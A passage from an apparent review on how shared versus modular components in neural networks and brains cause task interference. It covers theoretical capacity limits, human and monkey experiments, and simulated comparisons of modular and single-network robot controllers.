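Learning more tasks with shared encodings can severely limit how many a network can do at once. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs could learn ten tasks with no shared endpoints and do all ten at once. If it learned all 100 possible tasks with shared encodings, it could do only one at a time, because for any two tasks, it would have learned another that links them.

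### What happens as networks grow

Petri and colleagues found that the number of tasks a network can run together grows in proportion to its size if the designer picks the most compatible set. If the tasks are picked at random, the expected number grows far more slowly than the network does. The later journal version, *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2021), describes a tension between the flexibility that sharing brings and the number of independent tasks a network can do in parallel.

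A simplified calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a network has learned each possible link with probability p, and the situation demands m tasks whose inputs and outputs are all different. There are m(m − 1) possible cross-links among those tasks, and a single one is enough to cause a conflict. The chance that all m tasks can run together is therefore

(1 − p)^(m(m − 1)).

If the network has learned 5 per cent of the possible links, this chance is 90 per cent for two tasks, 74 per cent for three, 36 per cent for five and 1 per cent for ten. The formula does not include the size of the network, so doubling the inputs and outputs does not change the chance if the network still learns the same proportion of the possible links.

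Size does help if each input keeps the same number of tasks. With about five tasks per input, the chance of running ten tasks together rises from 1 per cent in a network with 100 inputs to 64 per cent in one with 1,000. Petri and colleagues held the average number of connections fixed, drew a set of γ tasks at random, and calculated the expected number φ that could run together. Their main result was that φ/N fell steeply as the layer size N grew. But φ can never exceed γ, so for any fixed γ part of the fall comes from dividing by a larger N. The result therefore means that a growing network can use a shrinking share of its abilities together, not that a larger network fails more often at the same ten tasks.

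The calculation also assumes that two tasks either ruin each other or have no effect on each other. Petri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since in real networks one task may disturb another only slightly, or in only one direction. They also use approximate formulas that ignore most short loops in the graph, and because real conflicts tend to cluster, they treat their estimate of φ/N as an upper bound.

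The distribution of sharing matters as well as the amount. Petri and colleagues found that, for the same average overlap, uneven networks can run more tasks at once than uniform ones. Suppose 18 tasks link nine inputs to nine outputs. If the tasks form a ring, with two at every input and two at every output, at most six can run together. Now suppose nine of the tasks link each input to its own output, eight link the first input to the other outputs, and the last links the second input to the first output. Eight tasks can then run together, as long as the first input stays idle. A designer who wants spoken commands to reach every part of a robot could follow the same plan by concentrating the sharing in the command system and keeping the other inputs apart.

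### A guarantee for every set of tasks

A network can have a high maximum capacity even when a group of essential tasks all interfere with each other. Alon and colleagues give an example in which half of a network's inputs can be used at once, but another set of tasks can only run one at a time. They therefore propose a stricter measure, which considers every set of k tasks with separate inputs and outputs. A network's score is the fraction α of tasks that can run together without conflict in the worst such set.

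They then proved a limit that holds however the designer arranges the links. If a network has n inputs and n outputs, with d tasks at each, it has some set of n tasks, all with different endpoints, of which no more than

9n / √d

can run together. With 8,100 tasks at every input and output, this is a tenth of the set. With 81 or fewer it is the whole set, so the theorem rules out nothing for a robot of modest abilities. Its value is that it establishes a trend without assuming that anyone drew the links or the tasks at random.

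The limit is stricter for deeper networks. It falls in proportion to d^(−1/2) with two layers of nodes and d^(−3/4) with four. Alon and colleagues suspect that interference gets worse with each added layer, but left this as an open problem.

They also found networks in which half of any small set of tasks is guaranteed to run together. The links in these networks look random and form few short loops. Half is the best possible guarantee, because some pairs, such as the robot's tasks a and c, cannot run together. For n inputs with d tasks each, the guarantee covers sets of up to roughly log n / log d tasks, ignoring a constant factor. With a million inputs and ten tasks each, that is about six, so even a very large network has this guarantee only for small sets.

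### Testing the model on 480 networks

Petri and colleagues checked the model by training 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks. Each network received a stimulus with four to six separate dimensions and a second input that specified the task. Both inputs fed a hidden layer of 100 units, which fed the output. The researchers trained each network on one task at a time until its error was very small. Then they switched on several task signals together and looked for the largest set of tasks the network could do with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

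They predicted the size of that set from the network's internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity of the hidden units and of the output units. If two tasks' averages correlated above 0.8 in either layer, they counted the tasks as sharing a part. They worked out the indirect conflicts in the same way, drew the graph, and found the largest conflict-free set. The predictions matched what the networks could do almost perfectly, even though interference in these networks was graded and could be asymmetric.

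This result is encouraging for predicting a whole controller's behaviour from tests of its separate abilities. Every network did every single task well, so accuracy on those tasks could not have predicted which combinations would fail, but the internal activity during them was enough to do so. However, the researchers had fixed the weights from the task signals to the hidden layer so that tasks with a common input would share an encoding. The experiment therefore confirms the effects of sharing but does not show how much sharing ordinary training produces. An exact search also takes on the order of 1.2^M steps for M tasks, which is about 240 for 30 tasks and about 10⁷⁹ for 1,000, so larger networks need the approximate formulas.

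The model also covers only one source of unexpected behaviour, interference between tasks that somebody has already listed. In the coin game described earlier, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both map the screen to the agent's movements, so the graph represents them by the same link. An agent that has learned the wrong one looks the same in the graph as an agent that has learned the right one. The graph also cannot show what a controller will do with an input unlike any in training. A controller with no conflicts could still pursue an unintended objective while doing everything else smoothly.

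### Why learning favours shared parts

Separate parts would avoid these conflicts, but a network usually learns faster when its tasks share an encoding, because what it learns for one task transfers to others. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, treated the choice as a problem of maximising reward. They imagined an agent with four inputs and four outputs, which gave 16 possible tasks. It could learn four shared encodings, one for each input, or 16 separate ones, one for each task. The shared encodings took less practice to learn but allowed only one task at a time.

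In their scheme, a correct task earns one point. An agent that has to queue its tasks loses C points on the second task, 2C on the third and 3C on the fourth. In the simulations, 70 per cent of trials demanded one task, and two, three and four tasks came up on 10 per cent of trials each. That makes 1.6 tasks per trial on average, and the average loss from queueing comes to

0.1 × C + 0.1 × 3C + 0.1 × 6C = C.

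Suppose the agent has 1,000 trials and masters the shared encodings at about trial 200 and the separate ones at about trial 400. The shared encodings then earn roughly 800 × (1.6 − C) points, and the separate ones earn 600 × 1.6 = 960. Sharing encodings and doing the tasks one at a time therefore earns more when C is below 0.4. Sagiv and colleagues calculate that this break-even value rises to about 0.75 if the agent values early rewards a little more than late ones. Their simulated agent, which had to estimate its own learning speed as it learned, also preferred shared encodings over a wide range of settings.

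Sagiv and colleagues suggest this is one reason why people accept such tight limits on doing several things at once. Because life is short, learning a skill quickly is worth more than being able to combine it with others later. The argument is weaker for a machine with a long working life. If the agent had a million trials instead of a thousand, and no preference for early rewards, the break-even penalty for queueing would drop to about 0.0003, and almost any penalty would favour separate parts. Sagiv and colleagues also assumed the advantage in learning speed when they chose the learning curves, and left out any benefit that shared encodings might have for tasks the agent meets later. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Reward Rate Optimization* (Petri, Musslick and Cohen, 2024) later treated the same choice in terms of how much reward an agent earns per unit of time.

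Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, used real learning curves from a deep network. Their simulated drone flew over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. It had two inputs, a satellite position and a camera image, and two outputs, an object's location in the image and its type. Pairing each input with each output gives four tasks, at most two of which can run together. When the tasks shared more hidden units, the network learned faster but made more errors when doing two tasks at once. Some errors remained even with no shared units, so the overlap the researchers controlled was not the only source of interference.

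Training could also reduce the overlap between tasks. Ravi and colleagues started with heavily shared networks and varied how much they practised doing two tasks together, up to 90 per cent of their training. More of this practice slowed learning but reduced errors on combined tasks, and it made the internal activity for different tasks less alike, especially in the later layers. So a network that practises the combinations it will need can develop more specialised components without a designer dividing it up.

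They then added a second learner that chose between the two kinds of practice without knowing the cost of queueing. Over 5,000 trials, it earned nearly as much as the better of the two fixed choices when the cost was very low or very high. It did worse at intermediate costs, where it took longer to learn which was better. When the researchers added noise to the drone's inputs, sharing became more advantageous, perhaps because pooling information helps more when each piece is unreliable.

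### Doing one task at a time

Queueing works because it keeps one end of each unwanted link inactive. If the delivery robot stops before it answers a question, its wheels are not accepting commands, so the word "left" cannot steer them. Petri and colleagues suggest that this is why people concentrate on one demanding task at a time. On their account, the limit comes from the shared parts, and mental control exists to prevent interference between tasks.

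Taking turns on shared parts delays the robot's tasks. If each task takes 20 milliseconds and must run every 100 milliseconds, five tasks fill the schedule and a sixth has to wait too long. A drone can postpone identifying a whale, but not keeping itself level. The model therefore supports a mixed design, in which tasks that can't wait have their own parts and the rest take turns on shared ones. Similarly, the body regulates its internal state continuously while a person concentrates on something else. Running several copies of a trained network, each doing one task, also avoids the limit, but Ravi and colleagues point out that the memory and computation required grow with the number of tasks.

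When tasks take turns using a shared part, something must also decide which task uses it next. In *Cognitive Control*, a review of research on how people direct their own behaviour, Badre (2024) describes two ways the brain might represent tasks. It might assemble each task from reusable pieces, or store a separate, complete representation of each task for each context. Reusable pieces make a new task quick to set up, but tasks that share them can interfere with each other. Someone who writes a text message while talking may say a word they meant to type, because speech and typing use the same store of words.

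In many of the theories Badre reviews, the brain settles this competition by holding the current goal in working memory, where it strengthens the appropriate route from stimulus to response. The brain then needs a policy for what to admit to working memory and when to use it. People carry such policies from one task to another, and Badre describes experiments in which carrying over the wrong policy made them inefficient at a new task. A controller that learns how to choose among its shared parts could have the same problem if it applied an old rule to a new task, even if all the parts were intact.

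### People and networks that learn two tasks in succession

The theorems are about tasks that run at the same time. Interference can also happen over time, when learning a new task overwrites an old one. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested this with people and with simple networks that followed identical training schedules.

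The participants learned where six imaginary plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. In task A, the winter position was always the summer position plus a fixed angle, for example 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials, the researchers switched them without notice to task B, which had six new plants. The angle stayed the same for the Same group, shifted by 30 degrees for the Near group, and shifted by 180 degrees for the Far group. Finally, the researchers retested everyone on the plants from task A, without telling them whether their winter answers were right. The researchers analysed transfer in 305 people, about 100 in each group. For the analysis of interference, they left out people who had failed to learn task B.

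In the networks, a small change of rule damaged the old knowledge most. After task B, the Near networks applied the new angle to all the old plants. The Far networks returned to the old angle without error, but they had taken longer to learn the new one. In the Near networks, the two tasks used the same directions of activity (0 degrees apart). In the Far networks, the directions were 90 degrees apart, so learning one task did not disturb the other. The difference between the tasks was enough to produce this separation without any built-in modules.

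People showed the same pattern, but less sharply. The Near group, whose tasks were similar, began task B more accurately than the Far group, but at retest they were more likely to use the wrong angle. The difference in probability was about 0.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31). This measure does not capture the size of the error, which was smaller for the Near group. Using the new rule put a Near participant 30 degrees out, but would have put a Far participant on the opposite side of the ring.

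The Near group contained two kinds of learner. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 38 mostly applied the new angle to the old plants, and Holton and colleagues call them lumpers. The other 42, the splitters, went back to the old angle. The researchers reproduced much of this difference in networks by changing only the size of the initial weights. Networks with small initial weights learned the common rule, while those with large ones treated each plant more separately. The table gives accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 means the answer was on the opposite side of the ring, and guessing scores about 0.5.

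| | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks with small initial weights | Networks with large initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in accuracy when task B began** | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| **Accuracy for a plant whose winter position was never shown** | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| **Accuracy for summer positions in task A** | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Lumpers did better wherever a rule helped, but splitters remembered individual plants better. When Holton and colleagues asked at the end which half of the study each plant had come from, splitters were right 90 per cent of the time and lumpers 76 per cent. This makes it unlikely that the lumpers were simply trying harder.

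In a simplified picture, a lumper stores one number, the angle. At the start of task B that number is only 30 degrees out, so the new task is nearly solved. Correcting the number solves task B completely but makes answers on task A wrong by 30 degrees. A splitter stores a separate winter position for each plant, so learning task B neither benefits from task A nor damages it. Real participants were probably somewhere in between, but the example shows how the same stored number can cause both the benefit and the damage.

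The most useful result for predicting a controller's behaviour may be that both kinds of network learned both tasks, so their scores at the end of training would not have distinguished them. They differed only when they had to infer a plant's position, or after they had learned something else. An engineer who plans to keep training a robot after delivery would therefore need to repeat the old tests after each new lesson, and would have most reason to worry about lessons that closely resemble earlier ones.

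The sessions lasted only about 35 minutes, and the networks were far simpler than modern ones. The researchers confirmed the main effects in somewhat more complex networks, but they don't know whether a person who lumps plants would also lump other things. They also had no recordings of the participants' brain activity, so they could only infer from behaviour how it compares with the networks' internal activity.

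Sharing a rule between tasks doesn't always speed up learning. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) mixed two tasks together instead of teaching one after the other. Their 54 participants judged whether a seed would grow, using the amounts of sun and water for one kind of seed and its position on the screen for the other. Half of the participants could use the same rule for both tasks, and the researchers expected them to learn faster. Instead, this group got 60 per cent correct in training, compared with 67 per cent for those whose two rules differed.

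Both sets of information were on the screen in every trial, so participants had to ignore one while using the other, which may have made a common rule confusing. In recordings of brain activity, the two tasks initially produced similar patterns in the people with a common rule, but the patterns became less similar with practice. The gap in accuracy also narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant in the later test. Both groups were equally good with new examples. Networks trained on comparable tasks also took longer to separate the similar pair. The benefit of a shared component therefore seems to depend on both how much the tasks have in common and whether the learner can keep them distinct.

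### Shared components in the prefrontal cortex

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for shared components directly in the brains of two monkeys. Their three tasks happen to have the same layout as the robot's tasks a, b and c. In one, the monkey judged an object's shape and answered by looking towards one of two targets on one diagonal of the screen. In another, it judged the object's colour and answered on the other diagonal. The third task combined these, so the monkey judged colour and answered on the first diagonal.

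The researchers recorded from neurons in five brain regions and trained a classifier to tell from the neurons' activity whether the monkey was seeing red or green. A classifier trained on one colour task also worked on the other, although the monkey moved its eyes in different directions in the two tasks. Similarly, a classifier for eye movements worked across the two tasks that used the first diagonal. In the combined task, the shared colour signal appeared before the shared movement signal. The tasks shared colour encoding most clearly in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Other regions relied more on encodings specific to one task, so the brain seems to contain both shared and task-specific encodings.

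The monkeys did the tasks in separate blocks, and their brains weakened the signals that the current task did not need. When a monkey switched from judging shape to judging colour with the same pair of targets, the shape signal faded over many trials while the colour signal grew. The signal for the unused diagonal dropped within a few trials. On the graph, this amounts to closing the links that would let an irrelevant feature affect eye movements.

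The monkeys found it hardest to change tasks when the tasks shared an output. They had no cue for which task was in force. Fifteen trials into a block, they were right 85 per cent of the time on the only task that used the second diagonal, but 47 and 62 per cent of the time on the two that shared the first. When tasks reused a component, the monkeys had to work out which task it was now being used for, and for some time they answered partly by the old rule.

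The monkeys never had to do two of the tasks at once, so the experiment doesn't test the predicted limit on capacity. The researchers also recorded from neurons without silencing them, so they can't say which task would have failed without a given component. They had expected that months of training might give each task its own encoding in the brain, as practice at combined tasks did in the simulated drone. But these monkeys practised the tasks only one at a time, and their brains still used shared encodings for the tasks.

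## Experiments comparing modular and single-network controllers

There is a theoretical reason to expect shared parts to cause interference, but how much they cause in a working controller depends on what it learns in training. Researchers measure this by training a modular controller and a single network on the same tasks and comparing them. Few of these experiments keep everything else about the two controllers equal.

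### Two arms with twelve muscles

Li and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons in August 2026. They used MotorNet, which simulates muscles and limbs, to build two arms, each with a shoulder, an elbow and six muscles. The controllers learned two tasks. In the first, one hand reaches for one of eight targets, all 8 centimetres from its starting point. In the second, one hand stays in place while small random forces push it. The other hand rests during both tasks.

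The single network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, with 128 memory units. The modular controller has two GRUs with 64 units each. Each module receives all the information about both arms, and the muscle commands depend on the sum of the modules' outputs. The modules can exchange signals through a channel, but Li and colleagues switched it off for their most direct test. With the channel off, each controller has 69,900 parameters.

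The muscles are noisy, and strong commands produce more noise than weak ones. For a command u, the muscle receives

u(1 + kε),

where ε is a fresh random number with variance 1 and k sets the amount of noise. Li and colleagues combined four noise levels, from k = 0 to k = 0.2, with four penalties for using energy. In each of these 16 conditions they trained ten copies of each design from different random starting points (seeds), which made 160 trained controllers per design.

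A successful controller had to finish its reach within 2 centimetres of the target. During the hold, the variance of the hand's position had to stay below 25 square millimetres, a wobble of about 5 millimetres. The table gives averages and standard deviations over seeds and conditions.

| | Two modules, no communication | Single network | Two modules, delayed communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | 87.6 ± 13.8% | 68.9 ± 27.8% | 88.8 ± 10.0% |
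| **Distance from target after a reach** | 11.7 ± 4.1 mm | 9.1 ± 2.3 mm | 8.5 ± 1.7 mm |
| **Deviation from a straight path** | 4.6 ± 2.5 mm | 2.6 ± 0.5 mm | 2.2 ± 0.3 mm |
| **Variance of position while holding** | 11.3 ± 8.1 mm² | 18.7 ± 13.4 mm² | 10.5 ± 6.7 mm² |

With little noise, both designs did well. At intermediate noise (k = 0.05 and 0.1), the single network's success rate fell to between 38 and 53 per cent. The network could still reach the targets but often failed to hold still.

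The single network's recovery at the highest noise level was misleading because it depended on weak commands. Weak commands produce little noise, so a controller that barely activates its muscles can pass the holding test as long as the pushes are gentle. When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the pushes from the 0.5 newtons used in training to 1.5 newtons, the recovery was still visible, but at 4 newtons success collapsed. The two-module controller without communication also moved towards weak commands at the highest noise level, so its score there needs similar caution. An engineer who had tested the single network only at the lowest and highest noise levels would have expected it to work at the levels in between, where it performed worst.

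When reaching, the single network brought the hand closer to the target on average and moved it along a straighter path. The 2-centimetre tolerance hides this greater accuracy, and a stricter tolerance might have made the modular controller's lead much smaller.

Communication between the modules removed this disadvantage. When it was delayed by 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds, the two modules were slightly more accurate than the single network and kept their high success rate. With no delay, they were about as accurate as the single network, but their success rate dropped to 77.5 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that a delay may stop each module from relying too heavily on the other's current state, but they did not test this. Modules that communicate with a delay resemble Simon's insulated rooms, which behave separately in the short run and affect one another later.

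Li and colleagues also trained controllers to reach with one arm while holding the other still. The success rate was 78 per cent for two modules without communication and 48 per cent for the single network, a wider gap than when the arms took turns. The theory of interference predicts a wider gap, but this experiment used only five seeds per condition and counted successes slightly differently. Without retraining, the modular controllers still outperformed the single network when the researchers doubled the reaching distance or made the pushes four times as strong.

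### Why the two modules did better

To test whether the modules helped because each had specialised in one arm, Li and colleagues silenced one module at a time and measured the errors of both arms. They found no evidence of a stable division of labour, so the modules seem to have helped without specialising.

In the single network, 49,152 weights connect the memory units with one another. Dividing the units into two halves and setting the weights between the halves to zero gives exactly the two-module controller without communication. The single network can therefore represent everything that the modular one can, but training did not produce a solution as good. The modular controller's advantage must come from how the two designs learn.

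The two controllers had equal parameter counts, but 24,576 of the modular controller's 69,900 parameters were weights for signals from the communication channel, which was switched off, so only 45,324 could affect its behaviour. The modular design won with fewer working parameters, but a smaller single network might also have done better than the one tested. When Li and colleagues enlarged the single network to 78,513 parameters, its success rate fell to 64 per cent. They did not report results for a single network with about 99 memory units, which would have matched the modular controller's number of working parameters.

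In another control, they kept the two modules separate but gave each one an extra connection from its own previous state. This lowered the success rate from 87.6 to 78.1 per cent, a drop about half as large as the difference between the modular controller and the single network. This result is a reason for caution, because the change did not involve the boundary between the modules.

### Whether a smaller spread means more predictable behaviour

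The two-module controller's success rate had a standard deviation of 13.8 points, about half the single network's 27.8. This does not necessarily mean that the two-module controller is more predictable, because the spread, like the one Staples reported, is between separately trained controllers rather than repeated runs of one. In this comparison, the noise and the energy penalty also differed.

The smaller spread helps a team that must choose a design before it knows how noisy its motors will be. But the single network's success depended heavily on the noise level, so an engineer who had measured success at every level could have predicted some of its spread.

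A high average also leaves less room for spread, since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. The largest possible standard deviation is 33 points for the modular controller's average of 87.6 and 46 points for the single network's average of 68.9. The observed standard deviations were 42 and 60 per cent of these limits, so the modular controller was still more consistent after this correction.

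The order is reversed for accuracy. The deviation from a straight path had a standard deviation of 2.5 millimetres for the two modules without communication and 0.5 millimetres for the single network. A team that cared most about the hand's path could reasonably have called the single network more consistent.

### Agents with competing needs

Li and colleagues trained both modules towards one objective. Other designers give each module its own objective, such as the office robot's need to deliver parcels or to charge its battery. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this arrangement in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using an agent with four bodily needs.

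The agent moves around a grid that contains four resources, such as food and water, each most plentiful in a different place. It has an internal level of each resource, which rises when the agent stands where that resource is plentiful and otherwise falls slowly. The agent has to keep all four levels close to 5, and it sees only the nearby squares and its own levels.

The reward comes from a theory that Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe in detail. They define a drive as the distance between the body's present state and its ideal one, and a reward as a reduction in drive. Dulberg and colleagues gave their single network one drive that combined all the needs. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from 5, this drive was

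D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴).

The modular agent had four learners, one for each need, and each learner had its own drive, Dᵢ = dᵢ². Each learner received the same information as the single network, and both agents had about 1.09 million parameters.

Each learner estimates how much future reward an action will bring for its own need. The agent adds the four estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose only two needs matter, and the food learner rates moving north, east and south at 5, 4 and 0, while the water learner rates them at 0, 4 and 5. The totals are 5, 8 and 5, so the agent goes east, although neither learner rated east highest. This compromise is sensible if there is some food and water to the east, but an observer who knew only each learner's highest-rated action would have predicted the wrong move.

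The modular agent needed almost no imposed exploration. Learning agents usually take random actions early in training so that they don't settle too soon on a poor strategy. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over periods of between one and 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods, but the modular agent did as well as the best single networks even with a one-step period.

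Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When thirst leads the agent to water, for example, the module that learns to find food also learns what is there. This is efficient, but it could make the agent harder to supervise. An engineer can switch off random actions after training, but exploration caused by competing needs would continue for as long as the needs compete.

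### A distribution shift and a confounding reward

Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of each agent's four internal levels at 20, a value new to both agents, and nothing the agents did could change it. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, while the single-network agent's other levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

Some of this difference may come from the reward formula and not from the division into modules. Suppose one of the other levels is 1 unit away from its ideal and the agent corrects it. Before the shift, with all the other levels ideal, the single network earns a reward of 1. After the shift, the fixed level is 15 units from its ideal, so the reward is

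√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002.

The reward for the same useful action is now about 450 times smaller. In the modular agent, the responsible learner still receives a reward of 1. Yoshida and colleagues describe the general effect in the theory, where a large unmet need can reduce the reward for satisfying a different one. They report that animals show a similar competition between needs.

A single network could avoid this problem if its reward were the sum of the four separate rewards, but Dulberg and colleagues did not test that version. Their result is therefore good evidence for separating objectives but weaker evidence for separating networks. The modular agent's other learners also received the unfamiliar value of 20 as an input, so restricted access to information does not explain their stability.

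The journal study that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), proposed that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. Staples's 2026 agent, which also balanced competing needs, is a more recent comparison but not a replication. Its results support the claim about performance more than any claim about consistency.

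### Having modules and having specialists

Dulberg and colleagues assigned every learner its job by giving it a reward. Designers often hope that training will find a good division of labour without such help. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* by creating problems for which they already knew the right division.

Each problem contains several rules, and a label determines which one applies. For example, with the inputs 1 and 2, the right answer is 3 if the label means "add" and 2 if it means "multiply". The problems in the experiments had between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular networks had one module for each rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four types of model.

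| Model | What decides how much each module contributes |
|---|---|
| **Monolithic** | Nothing, because one network handles every rule |
| **Modular** | Each module produces an answer and a confidence score, using both the inputs and the label |
| **Modular-op** | A learned router that uses only the label |
| **GT-Modular** | The experimenters, who assign one module to each rule ("GT" stands for ground truth) |

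Comparing each model with the next separates several effects. The difference in performance between Monolithic and Modular measures the benefit of modules alone. In Modular-op, irrelevant inputs can't affect the router, but the model still has to learn how to divide the work among its modules. GT-Modular has the correct division from the start, so its lead over Modular-op measures how much performance is lost by having to learn it.

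Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of three kinds and various sizes. GT-Modular usually did best, both on familiar data and after distribution shifts such as longer sequences or more widely scattered inputs. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Ordinary modular networks generally beat single networks, but often by a small margin. When there were few rules, single networks did about as well and sometimes better.

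Specialisation was therefore valuable, but ordinary training rarely achieved it. Some modules were hardly used while others handled several rules, a problem known as collapse. If there are R equally common rules and R modules, and p is the least-used module's share of the work, one measure of collapse is

1 − Rp.

With four modules, this measure is 0 if each does a quarter of the work, 0.8 if the least-used one does 5 per cent, and 1 if one module does none. As the number of rules increased, both collapse and the match between modules and rules worsened. These problems were somewhat milder in Modular-op than in Modular but still occurred, so even a router that uses only the relevant label can fail to divide the work correctly.

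More rules make the search harder. If we assigned each of R rules at random to one of R modules, the chance that every rule would get its own module would be R!/Rᴿ. This is 50 per cent for two rules, 9 per cent for four and about two in ten trillion for 32. Training does not assign rules at random, but it does need a starting point, and good ones become scarce as the number of rules grows.

The way these networks combine their outputs can also reinforce an early imbalance between modules. The larger a module's share of the output, the more strongly each correction affects it. If one module has a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first receives a correction nine times as large for the same error. It may then improve faster and be given even more of the work. The training objective does not penalise this, because a module that receives the label can learn two rules and still give correct answers.

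Mittal and colleagues mention penalties for uneven use of modules as a possible remedy. These would reduce collapse but would not guarantee specialisation, because a router that picked modules at random would use them all equally, and every module would then have to learn every rule.

Collapse can mislead an engineer who tries to predict a controller's behaviour from its diagram. Seeing 32 modules and 32 rules, the engineer may assume that testing one module covers one rule. If a single module handles five rules, repairing it for one of them could damage the other four. The experiments show that a modular network can fail to specialise even when a good division exists and would improve its performance. They don't establish how often collapse happens in robots, because they used artificial rules, unlimited data and no tuning for each model.

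### Longer lists and unfamiliar controls

Another way to obtain specialists is to train each part separately. *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning* (Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera, 2019) uses the task of sorting lists of digits. Two pointers mark positions in the list. A control module repeatedly chooses one of five operations: moving either pointer, returning a pointer, swapping two digits and stopping.

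The researchers trained the modules in two ways. In the modular version, each module learned its own operation from examples before the researchers joined them together. In the version they called monolithic, they trained the whole assembly together. Both versions had the same wiring, so the experiment tested the effect of training parts separately, not of dividing a network into parts.

Separate training was faster by orders of magnitude and gave more stable results. But the network trained as a whole was better at sorting lists longer than any in training, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the lists grew. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suspect that the separate modules did worse partly because of the extra requirements in their training, which used noisy inputs and demanded very clear-cut outputs. The separate modules generalised slightly better when the learning rate was increased.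 Unlike them, the whole network also received corrections that reflected how its modules affected one another.

Small errors can add up when a controller uses the same modules many times. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, independent of the other steps. Sorting seven digits by this method takes about 21 steps, so the whole list is sorted correctly 81 per cent of the time. A list of 14 digits takes about 91 steps and is sorted correctly only 40 per cent of the time. An engineer could predict this decline, but only if the modules' errors stayed as rare and independent as they were in the tests.

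Modular agents did better in an experiment on steering, reported in 2024 in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*. An agent that steers towards a target has to keep track of its own position. It can predict its movement from the commands it has given, or observe how far it has moved. The best balance depends on which source is more reliable. If the prediction has an error variance of P and the observation R, the observation should receive a weight of

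P / (P + R).

This weight, called the Kalman gain, becomes important when the controls change. Suppose a command that used to move the agent 1 metre now moves it 2 metres. An agent that gives its observation a weight of 0.8 will estimate that it moved 1.8 metres. With a weight of 0.2, it will estimate 1.2 metres and may steer past the target.

The modular agents learned efficiently which source to trust. Less divided ("holistic") agents relied on prediction even in some conditions where observation was more reliable. After ten times as much training they learned suitable weights, but they still coped less well with altered controls and unexpected disturbances. A modular design can therefore help after a distribution shift if its divisions suit the problem, as they apparently did here. However, the sorting experiment suggests that separately trained parts may lack something they could only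 have learned together.

### Copies of one module in changing bodies

Some of the more striking results on adaptation come from general modules rather than specialised ones. Kvalsund and Lepperød review experiments with robots that run copies of one general module throughout the body, like the copied leg controllers described earlier. In some designs, neighbouring copies also exchange messages.

When a robot controlled by copies of one module loses part of a limb, the module at the stump receives different inputs and may change its role to suit them, because it has learned to work in many positions. Controllers of this kind, trained on several bodies, have also moved bodies that were absent from training. Adding a leg requires only more copies of the module, whereas an ordinary single network needs new weights to accept the extra leg's sensors.

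Kvalsund and Lepperød hypothesise that every position in the body gives the module a different view of the same task. Training would then contain many small distribution shifts, and the module would have to learn something that holds across all of them. The theory behind this hypothesis is still incomplete.

These controllers are more flexible but somewhat less predictable. The robot's behaviour emerges from many copies interacting, so an engineer can't explain it by studying one module. Kvalsund and Lepperød also warn that self-organising systems can be less exact than other designs. They expect the benefits to be greatest for machines that have to tolerate noise and damage, and an undamaged robot in a tidy room may gain little.

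In *MeMo*, Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to reuse modules after training them on only one robot. They divided the robot into physical assemblies, such as legs and sections of the body, and trained a module for each type. A boss network sends signals to the modules, and each module turns its signal into commands for several motors. A leg module is specialised because it controls only legs, but it has to work for every leg.

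The difficulty was to make the modules do enough of the work. If a leg module simply passed the boss's signals on to the motors, the boss for a new robot would have to learn every detail of walking again. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues therefore added random noise η to the boss's signals while the modular controller learned to imitate an expert. For a state s, with boss B, module W and expert F, training minimised the average of

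(W(B(s) + η) − F(s))².

The training loss is roughly the ordinary imitation error plus a penalty for changes the noise causes in the module's output. Training therefore favours a module that turns a wide range of signals into a small set of coordinated movements.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues moved the trained modules from a six-legged centipede to a twelve-legged one, and from a four-fingered claw to a five-fingered one. The boss controller still had to be retrained for each new body. The new robots learned at least as quickly as robots using two rival designs that also reused earlier training, and in some cases more quickly. According to the researchers, the rivals that passed messages between parts tended to overfit to the original robot.

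Copies of a general module have controlled unfamiliar bodies well after training on a variety of bodies. When a controller had only one body to learn from, telling it in advance which motors belong together helped. But a person had to supply that information, and it would have been less useful if the new robot had different parts. The two results need not conflict, because the controllers trained on different numbers of bodies.

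The small set of movements makes a leg easier to test and harder for the boss module to misuse. But it could also prevent the robot from using a leg in an unusual way, such as to push open a door, unless engineers retrained the leg module.

### From simulated limbs to working machines

Small simulations allow experiments that would be impractical with real machines, such as building and testing 160 copies of each robot. The right division of labour for a household robot is also unknown. Mittal and colleagues could separate the value of specialisation from the difficulty of learning it only because they had written the rules themselves and so knew the right division.

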